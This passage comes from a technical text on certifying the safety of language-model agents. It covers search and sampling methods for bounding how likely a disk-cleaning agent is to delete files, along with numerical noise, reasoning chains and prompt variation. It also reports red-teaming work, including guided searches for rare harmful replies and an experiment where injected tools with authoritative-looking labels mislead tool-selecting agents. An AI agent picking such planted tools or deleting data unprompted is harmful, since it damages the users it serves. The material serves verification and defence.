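A search can bound the sum without computing all of it. The program keeps a list of beginnings of replies, which at first holds only the empty reply, with all the probability unexplored. It repeatedly picks a beginning, runs a forward pass on the prompt plus that beginning to get the probability of each possible next token, and replaces the beginning with its one-token continuations, multiplying the probabilities along the way. When a reply is complete, the parser maps it to an action, and the program moves the reply's probability from the unexplored mass to that action's total.

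The program can stop at any time. If $C_a$ is the total found so far for action $a$ and $R$ is the unexplored mass, then

$$C_a \;\le\; \pi(a \mid s) \;\le\; C_a + R,$$

because at worst every unexplored reply means $a$, and at best none does. Suppose a search of the disk agent's replies has classified 0.0018 of the probability as deletion and 0.9970 as other actions, with 0.0012 unexplored. The interval for deletion is [0.0018, 0.0030].

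The same 0.0012 appears in the upper bounds of the other actions too, but nature can assign it only once, since the probabilities must add up to 1. If the 0.9970 consists of 0.9000 for continuing and 0.0970 for finishing, the chance of a deletion per job lies between 0.018 and 0.030. Even the lower figure exceeds the limit of 0.01, so this search could stop here.

Confirming that an agent is safe takes much more work than this. An agent that finishes with probability 0.098 at each step meets the requirement only if its deletion probability is below about 0.001, so the search must continue until the unexplored probability mass is below that threshold, even if it never finds a deletion.

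### A fixed cut-off at every token

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* uses a tool called LLMChecker to build a Markov chain whose states are the beginnings of a text. At each step, the tool takes tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has taken $k$ of them. It sends the remaining probability to an extra state that the chain cannot leave. It repeats this for a fixed number of tokens, and the model checker Storm then computes the chance of reaching a text with some property, such as a match with a protected passage.

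The tests used six older models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. On 153 prompts, the Gemma models gave the three most likely tokens over 90% of the probability on average, which is the reason to expect a small chain to suffice, but the chains still grew fast. When Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" by five tokens, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, the chain had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability of a male-biased continuation was 0.0365.

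That number is exact for the truncated process but only a lower bound for the model itself, because the calculation treats everything in the remainder state as harmless. With $\alpha = 0.8$, up to a fifth of the probability can move to the remainder state at each token, and more if the limit $k$ takes effect first. After five tokens the explored part may be as small as $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the upper bound could be as high as 0.71. The paper's comparison shows some of this loss. For two tokens from Gemma-2B with $\alpha = 0.9$, lowering $k$ from 32,000 to 9 reduced the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and the result from 0.005 to 0.004.

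The remainder state makes the repair easy, because Storm can also compute the chance of reaching either an unsafe text or the remainder state on the same chain. This is a valid upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe text. The interval would still be wide, because the rule discards a fifth of the probability after every beginning and puts as much effort into continuing a very unlikely beginning as a likely one.

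### Searching the likeliest replies first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always picks the most probable unresolved beginning, wherever it is in the tree, and stops when every unresolved beginning has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance.

In the worked example, a toy model is asked to list the files in a folder. Any reply containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd` counts as a violation, and the tolerance is 0.08. After the first forward pass, the most likely openings are `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15 and `rm` with 0.12, while `chmod` has only 0.05. The program extends `ls` first and finds two complete harmless replies, `ls -la` with probability 0.30 and plain `ls` with 0.18. Later it finds a harmless `echo` command with 0.10 and the violation `rm -rf /home` with 0.09. After eight forward passes, no unexplored opening has a probability above 0.08. The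 harmless replies total 0.58, the violation has 0.09 and the remaining 0.33 is unexplored, so the probability of a violation is between 0.09 and 0.42.

No continuation can make a reply that starts with `rm` acceptable, so the program can count its full probability of 0.12 as a violation without extending the reply. It can do the same with the 0.05 for `chmod`. This raises the lower bound to 0.17 and takes three fewer forward passes.

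Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no search of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer forward passes than theirs. Any such search has to extend every beginning of a reply whose probability is above the tolerance, and theirs extends only those. It can still reach them all because a reply's probability never rises as the reply gets longer, so the shorter beginnings that lead to them are also above the tolerance. To save memory, the program also drops very unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the interval stays valid.

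The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The violations were leaking email addresses, in replies of up to 16 tokens, and writing insecure code or toxic text, in replies of up to 32. A prompt counted as risky if the search proved that the probability of a violation was more than 10%, and as safe if it proved that the probability was at most 10%.

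A second verifier, run for comparison, draws random replies and adds the probability of each new one to the right total. Its bounds are also valid, but repeated replies don't tighten them, and it recomputes every token of every reply. On toxicity, the ordered search certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. On the short email replies, the two verifiers reached nearly the same verdicts, but random drawing took 13 times as many forward passes.

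The email task came closest to what an agent needs. It took 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, and the average unexplored mass was at most 0.043 for every model. The longer replies left much more unexplored, as the results for Qwen3-4B show:

| Tolerance | Code: forward passes | Code: unexplored mass | Toxicity: forward passes | Toxicity: unexplored mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
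| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

On code, each tenfold cut in the tolerance takes about five times as many forward passes and removes just under 40% of the unexplored mass. If that trend held, reducing the unexplored mass from 0.153 to 0.001 would take a few hundred billion forward passes per prompt. This extrapolation is crude, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. A 10% threshold is also ten times looser than the 1% limit for the disk agent's whole job.

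Computing time is a smaller obstacle. With 32 prompts running at once on one server, the code task took 4.7 seconds per prompt. At that rate, processing the 14,551 states of the stock-market task from the previous section would take about 19 hours.

Most of these results are for temperature 1 without cut-offs. Narrower sampling settings in deployment can give a much tighter interval with less computation. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on code at temperature 0.7, with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20, the unexplored mass fell to 0.011 and the number of forward passes to 305. The number of prompts certified safe rose from 53 to 189, while the number certified risky barely changed, from 103 to 102. An unexplored mass of 0.011 is still about ten times too large for the disk agent.

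A search can also target harmful replies directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless replies, then extends partial replies that are likely and have activations similar to those of harmful ones. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling from Llama 3.2 3B found no harmful reply to one dangerous request. The directed search proved that the model gives a harmful reply with a probability of at least 4 in 10 million.

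Directed search can prove that a harmful reply is possible, but it can't show that an agent is safe, because it provides no upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented it and compared it with their own search on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma 3 12B. With the same budget, it certified 20 prompts as risky, and their search certified 47. For an agent, directed search would be most useful for finding rare deletion commands that an ordered search would leave unexplored. Each command it finds would raise the lower bound but not change the upper bound.

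### When the logits are uncertain too

So far, each token's probability has been exact. If the logits themselves are known only within limits, the probabilities need intervals as well. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula (at temperature 1) by $e^{z_a}$ gives

$$q_a = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne a} e^{\,z_i - z_a}}.$$

The probability of $a$ rises when its own logit rises and falls when any other logit rises. If each logit $z_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the highest possible probability of $a$ combines its own highest logit with the lowest logits of all the others. The lowest combines the opposite ends:

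$$\frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a}+\sum_{i\ne a}e^{u_i}} \;\le\; q_a \;\le\; \frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+\sum_{i\ne a}e^{l_i}}.$$

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the logit for deleting is 6 below the logit for continuing. The probability of deleting is $1/(1+e^6)$, or about 0.0025. If each logit may be off by 0.1, the gap can be anywhere from 5.8 to 6.2, so the interval for the probability of deleting is about [0.0020, 0.0030].

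Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute intervals for regions of states this way. They solve an optimisation problem to find the highest and lowest value of each logit over a region, then combine these limits into probability intervals. Anyone implementing the method should use the formula above, because the one printed in their paper has one minus the lowest logit where the lowest logit should be, presumably by mistake. For two actions with logits of exactly 0 and −5, the printed formula gives the first action an upper bound of about 0.002, although its probability is 0.993.

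The optimisation is infeasible for large language models, but the formula is still useful for small errors of known size, such as those from the computer's rounding.

### Numerical noise

The rounding noise on a shared server comes from batching. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the server processes simultaneous requests together, and that the size of this batch affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers.

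The size of the effect depends on the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, while FP16 stores 10 and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most likely token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics test across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

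One of their examples shows where such differences come from. At the point where two answers diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other, while "have" went from 43.91% to 46.65%. In logits, the gap between the two words shrank from 0.125 to 0. The gaps to the other listed words are also multiples of 0.125, apart from rounding, which is the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. So a single logit probably moved by one rounding step, and an error of 0.1 per logit, as in the example above, is realistic for this format.

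In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times in BF16, on four kinds of processor and with different batch sizes. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied the most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. They conclude that the noise matters only where several tokens are plausible.

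This is misleading for rare actions. Their measurements also show that the logits are about equally noisy at all probabilities. A small change $\Delta z$ in a token's logit changes its probability $q$ by about $q(1-q)\,\Delta z$, so the relative change is largest for rare actions. With $\Delta z = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025, a twentieth of its value, while a probability of 0.002 changes by 0.0002, a tenth of its value. The chance of a deletion per job then also changes by about a tenth.

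Errors can also build up over a reply. If every logit is within $\eta$ of its true value, each token's probability is off by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, and the probability of an $n$-token reply is off by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta n}$. For ten tokens and an error of 0.1, this factor is 7.4, and the interval [0.0018, 0.0030] widens to about [0.0002, 0.022], which is nearly useless. To get this upper end, we must multiply the deletions and the unexplored mass by the factor. Subtracting the other actions' reduced total from 1 would give a worse bound, because a small relative error in 0.9970 is large compared with 0.003. If 32-bit arithmetic keeps the errors below 0.0001, the factor is 1.002 and the interval hardly changes.

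These are worst cases. Most tokens in a command are nearly certain once the command has begun, and errors in different tokens partly cancel. But assuming that they cancel turns a guaranteed interval into an estimate. Wadhwa and colleagues saw the effect in practice when two runs of the same supposedly deterministic verification disagreed on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

Higher numerical precision makes a model's output less sensitive to batch size. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three models that always chose the most likely token. In BF16, the first token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed on 25%. In FP16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in FP32 no token changed for any input. Running entirely in 32 bits takes twice as much memory as 16 bits, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16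 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32.

The deployed agent has to use the same precision as the verifier. Even an exact analysis of the FP32 model describes a slightly different policy from the one the agent follows when served in BF16.

### Hidden probabilities, long replies and reasoning

All of this requires the model's next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for some models, while Anthropic's returned none. Providers change these rules, so an operator has to check them for the exact model in use. Wadhwa and colleagues say their method works for open-weight models and for developers who test their own models, but not for models accessed through such an API.

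A truncated list of token probabilities can still give a valid interval in simple cases. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.9995, all the others together have 0.0005, which the verifier can treat as unexplored mass. For an agent that answers with one token, a deletion missing from the list then has a probability of at most 0.0005. For longer commands, the verifier must also be able to supply the beginning of a reply and get the probabilities of the next token, which not every interface allows. The verifier also has to know whether the listed probabilities were calculated before or after the temperature and cut-offs were applied.

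Long replies are hard to verify even when the weights are available, because there are too many harmless variations for the search to cover. In an experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided in its reasoning to refuse a toxic request in 301 cases. The search could certify the answer as safe in only one of them, because a refusal can be phrased in many ways, each too unlikely for the search to reach.

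An agent's designer can avoid much of this. If the agent writes its command before any explanation, the parser can classify a reply as soon as the command is complete, so the wording of the explanation doesn't matter. If the program allows only a few one-token answers and removes all other tokens before sampling, a single forward pass gives every action's probability with no unexplored mass. Either change alters the policy, so the operator must deploy the agent in its modified form.

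Reasoning before the action is the most serious obstacle, because many current agents write long passages of it. The probability of an action is then an average over every chain of reasoning $c$ the model might write:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_c \Pr(c \mid s)\,\Pr(a \mid c, s).$$

The logits after one chain give only $\Pr(a \mid c, s)$ for that chain. Suppose 1% of chains conclude that the report is junk, and the agent then deletes it with probability 0.95. After the other 99% of chains, the agent almost never deletes it. The true deletion probability is 0.0095, but a tester who generates one chain and reads the logits after it will get a very narrow interval close to zero 99 times out of 100.

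Real models vary this much between chains. Wadhwa and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B write 50 chains for each of ten code prompts and ten toxicity prompts, then computed bounds on the answer after each chain. Nine of the code prompts and seven of the toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

A verifier cannot feasibly search through the chains. Even if every token of a 1,000-token chain had a probability of 0.99, the whole chain's probability would be about 0.00004, already below the smallest tolerance in the table above. The verifier can compute a tight interval for the action after each chain, but it has to sample the chains and average over them, so the result is a statistical estimate.

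Logits are therefore most useful for short decisions that the model makes without reasoning. The approval step from the previous section can be such a decision if the program accepts only a one-token yes or no. One forward pass then gives the probability of approval for a given prompt, however long the agent reasoned before it proposed the deletion.

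## Estimating intervals from samples

A tester who sees only an agent's replies can estimate its action probabilities by giving it the same decision many times. The tester first chooses a total error probability $\delta$, say 5%, and divides it among all the intervals in the model. Then, for each state, the tester fixes the prompt and sampling settings, collects $n$ independent replies, parses each reply into an action, and counts the actions. A formula turns each count into a probability interval.

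The replies must be independent. With a fixed random seed, 9,000 replies are 9,000 copies of one sample, and a server that stores and reuses its answers has the same effect. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the counts mix two policies.

When the program builds each prompt from the state variables alone, the tester can query the model about any state instead of waiting for a run to reach it. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the strongest of three kinds of access. The other two, running the system from its initial state and working from a fixed set of recordings, leave rarely visited states with few samples.

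### Two intervals for the same count

Suppose an action occurs $k$ times in $n$ replies, and let $\hat p = k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the error allowed for this one interval. The width depends only on $n$ and $\delta$. That is wasteful for a rare action, because its count varies much less from sample to sample than the count of an action with probability one half.

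The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper end $\overline p$ is the probability at which a count as low as $k$ would have a chance of only $\delta/2$, and its lower end $\underline p$ is the probability at which a count as high as $k$ would:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\overline p^{\,i}(1-\overline p)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\underline p^{\,i}(1-\underline p)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

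If the action never occurs in $n$ samples, the lower end of the interval is 0. A tester who only wants an upper bound can assign the whole error probability $\delta$ to that bound, which gives $\overline p = 1-\delta^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

With no deletions in 3,000 replies, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability of a deletion is about 0.001 by Clopper–Pearson and 0.022 by Hoeffding. Lowering the Hoeffding bound to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million replies without a deletion, 500 times as many.

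Now suppose the disk agent answers 9,000 times and deletes in 18 of them, which matches its true rate of 0.002. The 5% error is shared among three intervals:

| Action | Count | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8,100 | [0.892, 0.907] | [0.884, 0.916] |
| Finish | 882 | [0.091, 0.106] | [0.082, 0.114] |
| Delete | 18 | [0.0010, 0.0034] | [0, 0.018] |

The two methods give nearly the same intervals for the common actions. Their intervals for deletion differ so much that the upper bound on the chance of a deletion per job is 0.037 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.18 with Hoeffding.

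The choice between Hoeffding's bound and Clopper–Pearson looks less important in comparisons that don't single out rare events. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) calculates how many samples it takes to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701, about half as many. Clopper–Pearson needs the most samples, and so has the least advantage, when the probability is one half.

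Several familiar intervals are unsafe here. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, shrinks to the single point 0 when the count is 0. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) recommend a corrected form of the Wilson interval alongside Clopper–Pearson. In their later paper with Budde and colleagues, they warn that the corrected Wilson interval can miss the true value too often when the probability is close to 0 or 1 and the required confidence is high, as is the case for deletions. Existing software also needs checking. Of the ten tools in the same survey that can choose the number of samples automatically, only two used a sound method by default, and PRISM was not one of them.

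### Sharing the permitted error

The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' individual error probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds however the errors depend on one another. Suppose a model has 100 states with one unsafe action in each, and a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that every unsafe action has a probability of at most 0.001. Splitting the 5% error probability equally allows each bound a 0.0005 chance of being wrong. The tester then needs about 7,600 replies per state without a single unsafe action, or 760,000 in all. The number per state grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so with 10,000 states it would be about 12,200.

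Even if the true probability of an unsafe action is 0.0001 in every state, a tenth of the limit, more than half of the states will show at least one unsafe action in 7,600 replies. A better plan is to sample 15,000 replies per state. A state can then show up to three unsafe actions and still meet the limit, and about 93% of these states would pass.

The tester can divide the error unequally if they choose the division before seeing the replies. The upper bound on the disk agent's risk depends only on the highest deletion probability and the lowest finishing probability. Using a one-sided bound for each, with an error of 2.5% per bound, lowers the upper bound on risk from 0.037 to 0.033.

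Meggendorfer and colleagues measured several such savings on standard models. In a state with two possible outcomes, an interval for one probability determines the interval for the other, since the two add up to 1. Estimating one interval instead of two in these states reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.05 on average. Using the independence of samples from different states instead of the union bound reduced it by a factor of 1.01. Switching from Hoeffding to Clopper–Pearson reduced it by a factor of 1.28, in a calculation that assumed the worst case of probabilities near one half.

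Leaving out probabilities that can't affect the answer saved far more samples. If every file in some state has a backup that the agent can't touch, no later deletion in that job is unsafe, so the state needs no samples. With all their improvements, the researchers needed 2 to 134 times fewer samples for the same precision on nine verification problems, and more than ten times fewer on six of them.

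### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who plans for 3,000 replies without a deletion and then sees one will be tempted to continue sampling. With one deletion, about 4,750 replies give the same upper bound of 0.001, with two about 6,300, and with three about 7,750. Each of these bounds is valid if the tester chose that sample size in advance. But if the agent's true deletion probability is just above 0.001, and the tester checks at all four sizes and stops as soon as the bound reaches 0.001, the chance of wrongly certifying the agent is about 11% instead of 5%, because each check is another opportunity to pass by luck.

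The problem gets much worse if the tester can check the interval an unlimited number of times. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for the usual intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval eventually, once the permitted error is small enough. The sample average keeps fluctuating, and the intervals shrink slightly too fast to always contain the true probability. They found that the correctness proofs in six earlier papers on verifying decision processes from samples are flawed for this reason. The practical effect may be small, since they found no case where the implementations based on Hoeffding's bound failed reliably. Hoeffding's intervals are wide enough to hide the flaw, so a tester who switches to tighter ones loses that protection.

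One repair is to spread the error over a schedule of checks. The tester might allow the $i$-th check an error of $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, since these shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many checks follow. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first check gets 0.030 and needs about 3,500 clean replies instead of 3,000. Halving the share at every check fails if the checks are equally spaced, because the share then falls so fast that the intervals never shrink to a point, even with unlimited samples.

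A confidence sequence removes the schedule. It gives an interval after every reply, and with probability $1-\delta$ all of these intervals contain the true value, so the tester may stop at any time for any reason. One construction works like a series of bets against each candidate value $q$ for the deletion probability. Before reply $i$, the tester predicts a deletion with probability $u_i$, using only the earlier replies. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the reply is a deletion and 0 otherwise, and multiply the ratios

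$$M_n(q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i^{x_i}(1-u_i)^{1-x_i}}{q^{x_i}(1-q)^{1-x_i}}.$$

If $q$ is the true probability, each ratio has an expected value of 1, and $M_n(q)$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $M_n(q)$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the tester therefore discards every $q$ for which $M_n(q)$ reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

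The predictions affect the width of the interval but never its validity. Reaching an upper bound of 0.001 takes about 12,400 clean replies if the predictions start at one half and then follow the observed frequencies, and about 4,700 if they start at about one in a thousand. The fixed plan needs 3,000, so a tester who starts at about one in a thousand needs about 57% more replies to be able to stop at any time.

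Kueffner and colleagues compared these methods on standard verification models, counting the samples each needed to reach a required precision. On average, the only earlier method they considered sound needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their own best method needed 1.3 times as many. Their method bounds the average risk of the next state directly, instead of bounding every transition probability and combining the results. The older method needed about six times as many samples as the best when it used Clopper–Pearson intervals and a better schedule of checks, so confidence sequences don't account for the whole difference. The new programs also chose which actions to sample, so they could concentrate on the parts of the model that mattered. Someone testing a language model could similarly choose which states to sample, but the savings on these benchmarks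 don't predict how large the gain would be.

### From separate intervals to a whole chain

If all the intervals hold at once, so do all the bounds computed from them. The tester can therefore use the same samples to bound the chance of a deletion within six steps, the chance of a deletion at any time and the chance that the agent finishes its job, without dividing the error probability again. This global guarantee is useful for any model learned from data, because conclusions drawn from the model's best estimates can fail in other models that fit the data equally well. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, give an example from sepsis treatment. Changing the dose saves the patient in the learned model, but in another model consistent with the data, the patient does badly at any dose.

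A finite sample cannot rule out a transition that never appears in it, which matters when a guarantee has no step limit. For example, if a coin is tossed until it lands heads, the probability of eventually succeeding is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, and both cases are consistent with any finite run of tails. Such a guarantee therefore requires either a list of each state's possible successors or a known minimum probability for every transition. With a known minimum, the tester can sample until the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than one minus that minimum, which leaves too little probability for another successor.

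No such minimum is available for a language model that samples without cut-offs, because it gives almost every string a nonzero probability. The list is easier to get, because the parser recognises a fixed set of actions and the model of the environment defines where each one leads. An action the tester never saw then gets an interval from 0 to a small upper bound.

A lower bound of 0 on an action's probability can still make the result uninformative if the agent needs that action to leave a state. Suppose 3,000 replies sampled in some state include no deletion and no decision to finish. The deletion probability is at most about 0.001, but the finishing probability could be 0. In the worst case, the agent stays in that state until it deletes something, so the worst-case probability of a deletion is 1. Within ten steps, that probability is only about 0.01. Limiting the number of steps avoids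 the problem, as does sampling enough replies to observe the agent finishing.

For Markov chains learned from recorded runs, as in ProbGuard, the number of visits to a state is random and can depend on what happened earlier. Confidence sequences suit this case because they don't need a sample size fixed in advance.

### Averaging over reasoning chains

When a model reasons before acting, counting sampled actions discards information that the logits could provide. As the previous section explained, the action's probability is an average over everything the model might write first. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula and distinguishes this average from the probability of the answer without reasoning, so a tester can't switch the reasoning off to save time.

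The tester can sample a reasoning chain $c$ and compute the conditional probability $g(c)=\Pr(a\mid c,s)$ from the logits instead of sampling one action. The average of $g$ over many sampled chains has the same expected value as the fraction of deletions. Generating the chain takes nearly all the compute, so this extra information requires very little more.

Counting has two sources of random error: which chain the model writes, and which action it then picks. Let $X$ be 1 if the agent deletes and 0 otherwise. Then

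$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathbb E\big[g(c)\,(1-g(c))\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(g(c)\big).$$

Averaging $g$ removes the first term. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization, after results that C. R. Rao published in 1945 and David Blackwell in 1947 (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Averaging helps more when the agent decides after its reasoning than during it. If every chain leaves a deletion probability between 0.001 and 0.003, with all values equally likely, averaging reduces the variance by a factor of about 6,000. The earlier agent concludes in 1% of its chains that the report is junk, and then deletes it with probability 0.95. For that agent, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%, because the outcome is nearly settled once the chain is written. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports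 that two to four sampled continuations gave very stable estimates of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. Every continuation contributes to an entropy estimate, but four chains will usually include none of the 1% that conclude the report is junk.

The average also needs a different interval. Clopper–Pearson applies to counts of yes-or-no outcomes, while the values of $g$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The normal interval is unreliable here. Budde and colleagues give an example in which one run in 1,000 accounted for the entire average. A nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, mostly because the other samples included no such run.

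Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any independent values between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of samples, the same paper recommends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of the values. The largest and smallest averages within those bounds give an interval that always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as little as half as wide, but it is still far too wide for estimating the probability of a rare deletion.

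The empirical Bernstein interval is better suited to this case because it narrows when the observed values vary little. It also includes a margin of roughly $10/n$ at 95% confidence, regardless of the variance, to allow for chains that the sample missed. In the example with values between 0.001 and 0.003, this margin makes the upper bound from 3,000 chains about 0.005, slightly worse than the 0.0044 that Clopper–Pearson gives from counting six deletions in 3,000 replies. With 30,000 chains, averaging gives about [0.0017, 0.0023] and counting gives about [0.0015, 0.0026]. Averaging is then better, but the guaranteed interval improves far less than one would expect from the variance alone.

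A proven ceiling on $g$ would help much more. If the program's design ensures that no chain can raise the deletion probability above 0.01, Hoeffding's margin shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The largest value in the sample cannot replace such a proof, because the tester may never have drawn the dangerous chain.

If an action has several tokens, a search after each chain gives $g$ only as an interval. The tester can then average the upper ends for an upper bound and the lower ends for a lower bound. If the logits are hidden, the tester can instead continue each chain several times, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) does with 16 continuations from each partial chain. Continuations of the same chain are not independent samples of the agent, so the tester must treat 200 chains with 16 continuations each as 200 values between 0 and 1 rather than as 3,200 separate replies.

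Researchers have also tried averaging at every token instead of once at the end. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies this method to a measure of the difference between two models, adding up an exact expected value for each next token. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. For example, suppose the first token adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, and the second always cancels it. The total is always 0, so plain sampling has no error. Averaging token by token replaces the first change with its expected value of 0 but keeps the second, so the estimate is either 1 or −1.

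Re and colleagues generalise the method with a "potential", a number attached to each beginning of a reply. If this number were the exact chance that the reply will end in a deletion, the estimate would have no random error. That chance is unknown, so they approximate it from samples and combine the resulting estimate with the ordinary one in proportions chosen to minimise the variance. When they estimated the chance that a detector recognises watermarked text, the median reduction in variance was 36%. For another set of event probabilities, they started from importance sampling, which draws replies from a different distribution and corrects for the change with weights. The learned potentials reduced the variance by a further 12%, equivalent to drawing about 900,000 extra replies. These estimates can fall outside 0 to 1, so a tester who wants a guaranteed interval must first find bounds on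 them.

### Rare outputs and the lower end of the interval

Everything so far has concerned the upper end. The lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval stays at 0 until the tester sees the event, and an output with a probability of 4 in 10 million appears on average once in 2.5 million replies. The guided search by Nazeri and colleagues from the previous section can find such outputs much sooner. These are their results for four dangerous requests at temperature 1, with top-k set to 20 and a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method:

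| Model and request | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, first request | [0, 0.052] | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second request | [0, 0.092] | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, third request | [0, 0.119] | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Phi-4 | [0, 0.284] | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The search uses half its budget to extend the most promising partial replies and the other half to complete some of them with the most likely next tokens. A poor choice of replies wastes computation but can't make the bound wrong, because the program counts only harmful replies it has found. In one case, the search found harmful replies that began with an odd token. This token was always among Phi-4's ten most likely, but sampling would almost never pick it.

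The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it is. The upper ends of the intervals imply that sampling produced only about 10 to 70 replies per request, so its lower bound was almost certain to be 0. Most of the tests also counted a reply as harmful if it contained any word from a short list. A lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ would hardly change an operator's decision, although it does refute a claim that the output is impossible.

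A tester with access to the weights can combine search and sampling to improve the upper end too. Suppose a search has classified 85% of the probability and found no deletion. The tester picks unfinished sequences in proportion to their probabilities and lets the model complete them, so that every sample comes from the unexplored 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the overall deletion probability is at most 0.001, the tester only needs to show that deletions make up at most 1/150 of that remainder, which takes about 450 samples without a deletion instead of 3,000.

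## Allowing for other prompts and for drift

An interval measured on one prompt does not bound the action's probability on another. If the prompt described the same nearly full disk in different words, the deletion probability could be 0.0001 or 0.1. The interval also applies only to the model the tester queried, which the provider may have since replaced. A bound for a deployed agent has to cover the prompts the agent will receive and the model that will answer them.

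### How much wording matters

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* replaced "player" in "The player won because" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", and computed the probability of a male-biased continuation within three tokens. "Athlete" and "champ" gave clearly higher probabilities than "contestant" and "jock". These differences contain no sampling noise, because the paper's tool, LLMChecker, computes probabilities exactly within its cut-offs. Their sizes don't carry over to agents, though, because the models were small and old and were only writing text. The words also aren't exact synonyms. An engineer has the same problem with states, and must decide which texts describe the same state before measuring how much the agent's behaviour varies between them.

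For agents, the closest evidence concerns tool choice. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested agents that choose from a pool of 300 tools. A search program picks the ten tools that best match the request, and a language model chooses one from their names and descriptions. In the experiment, another language model added five tools with reassuring labels such as "[official]" or "v2" and replaced them in each of ten rounds, taking into account the agent's previous choice. A trial succeeded only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. After 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success was about 0.20 when the added tools looked authoritative but couldn't do the job. Without added tools, the four models tested (4 to 14 billion parameters) chose correctly 71–77% of the time.

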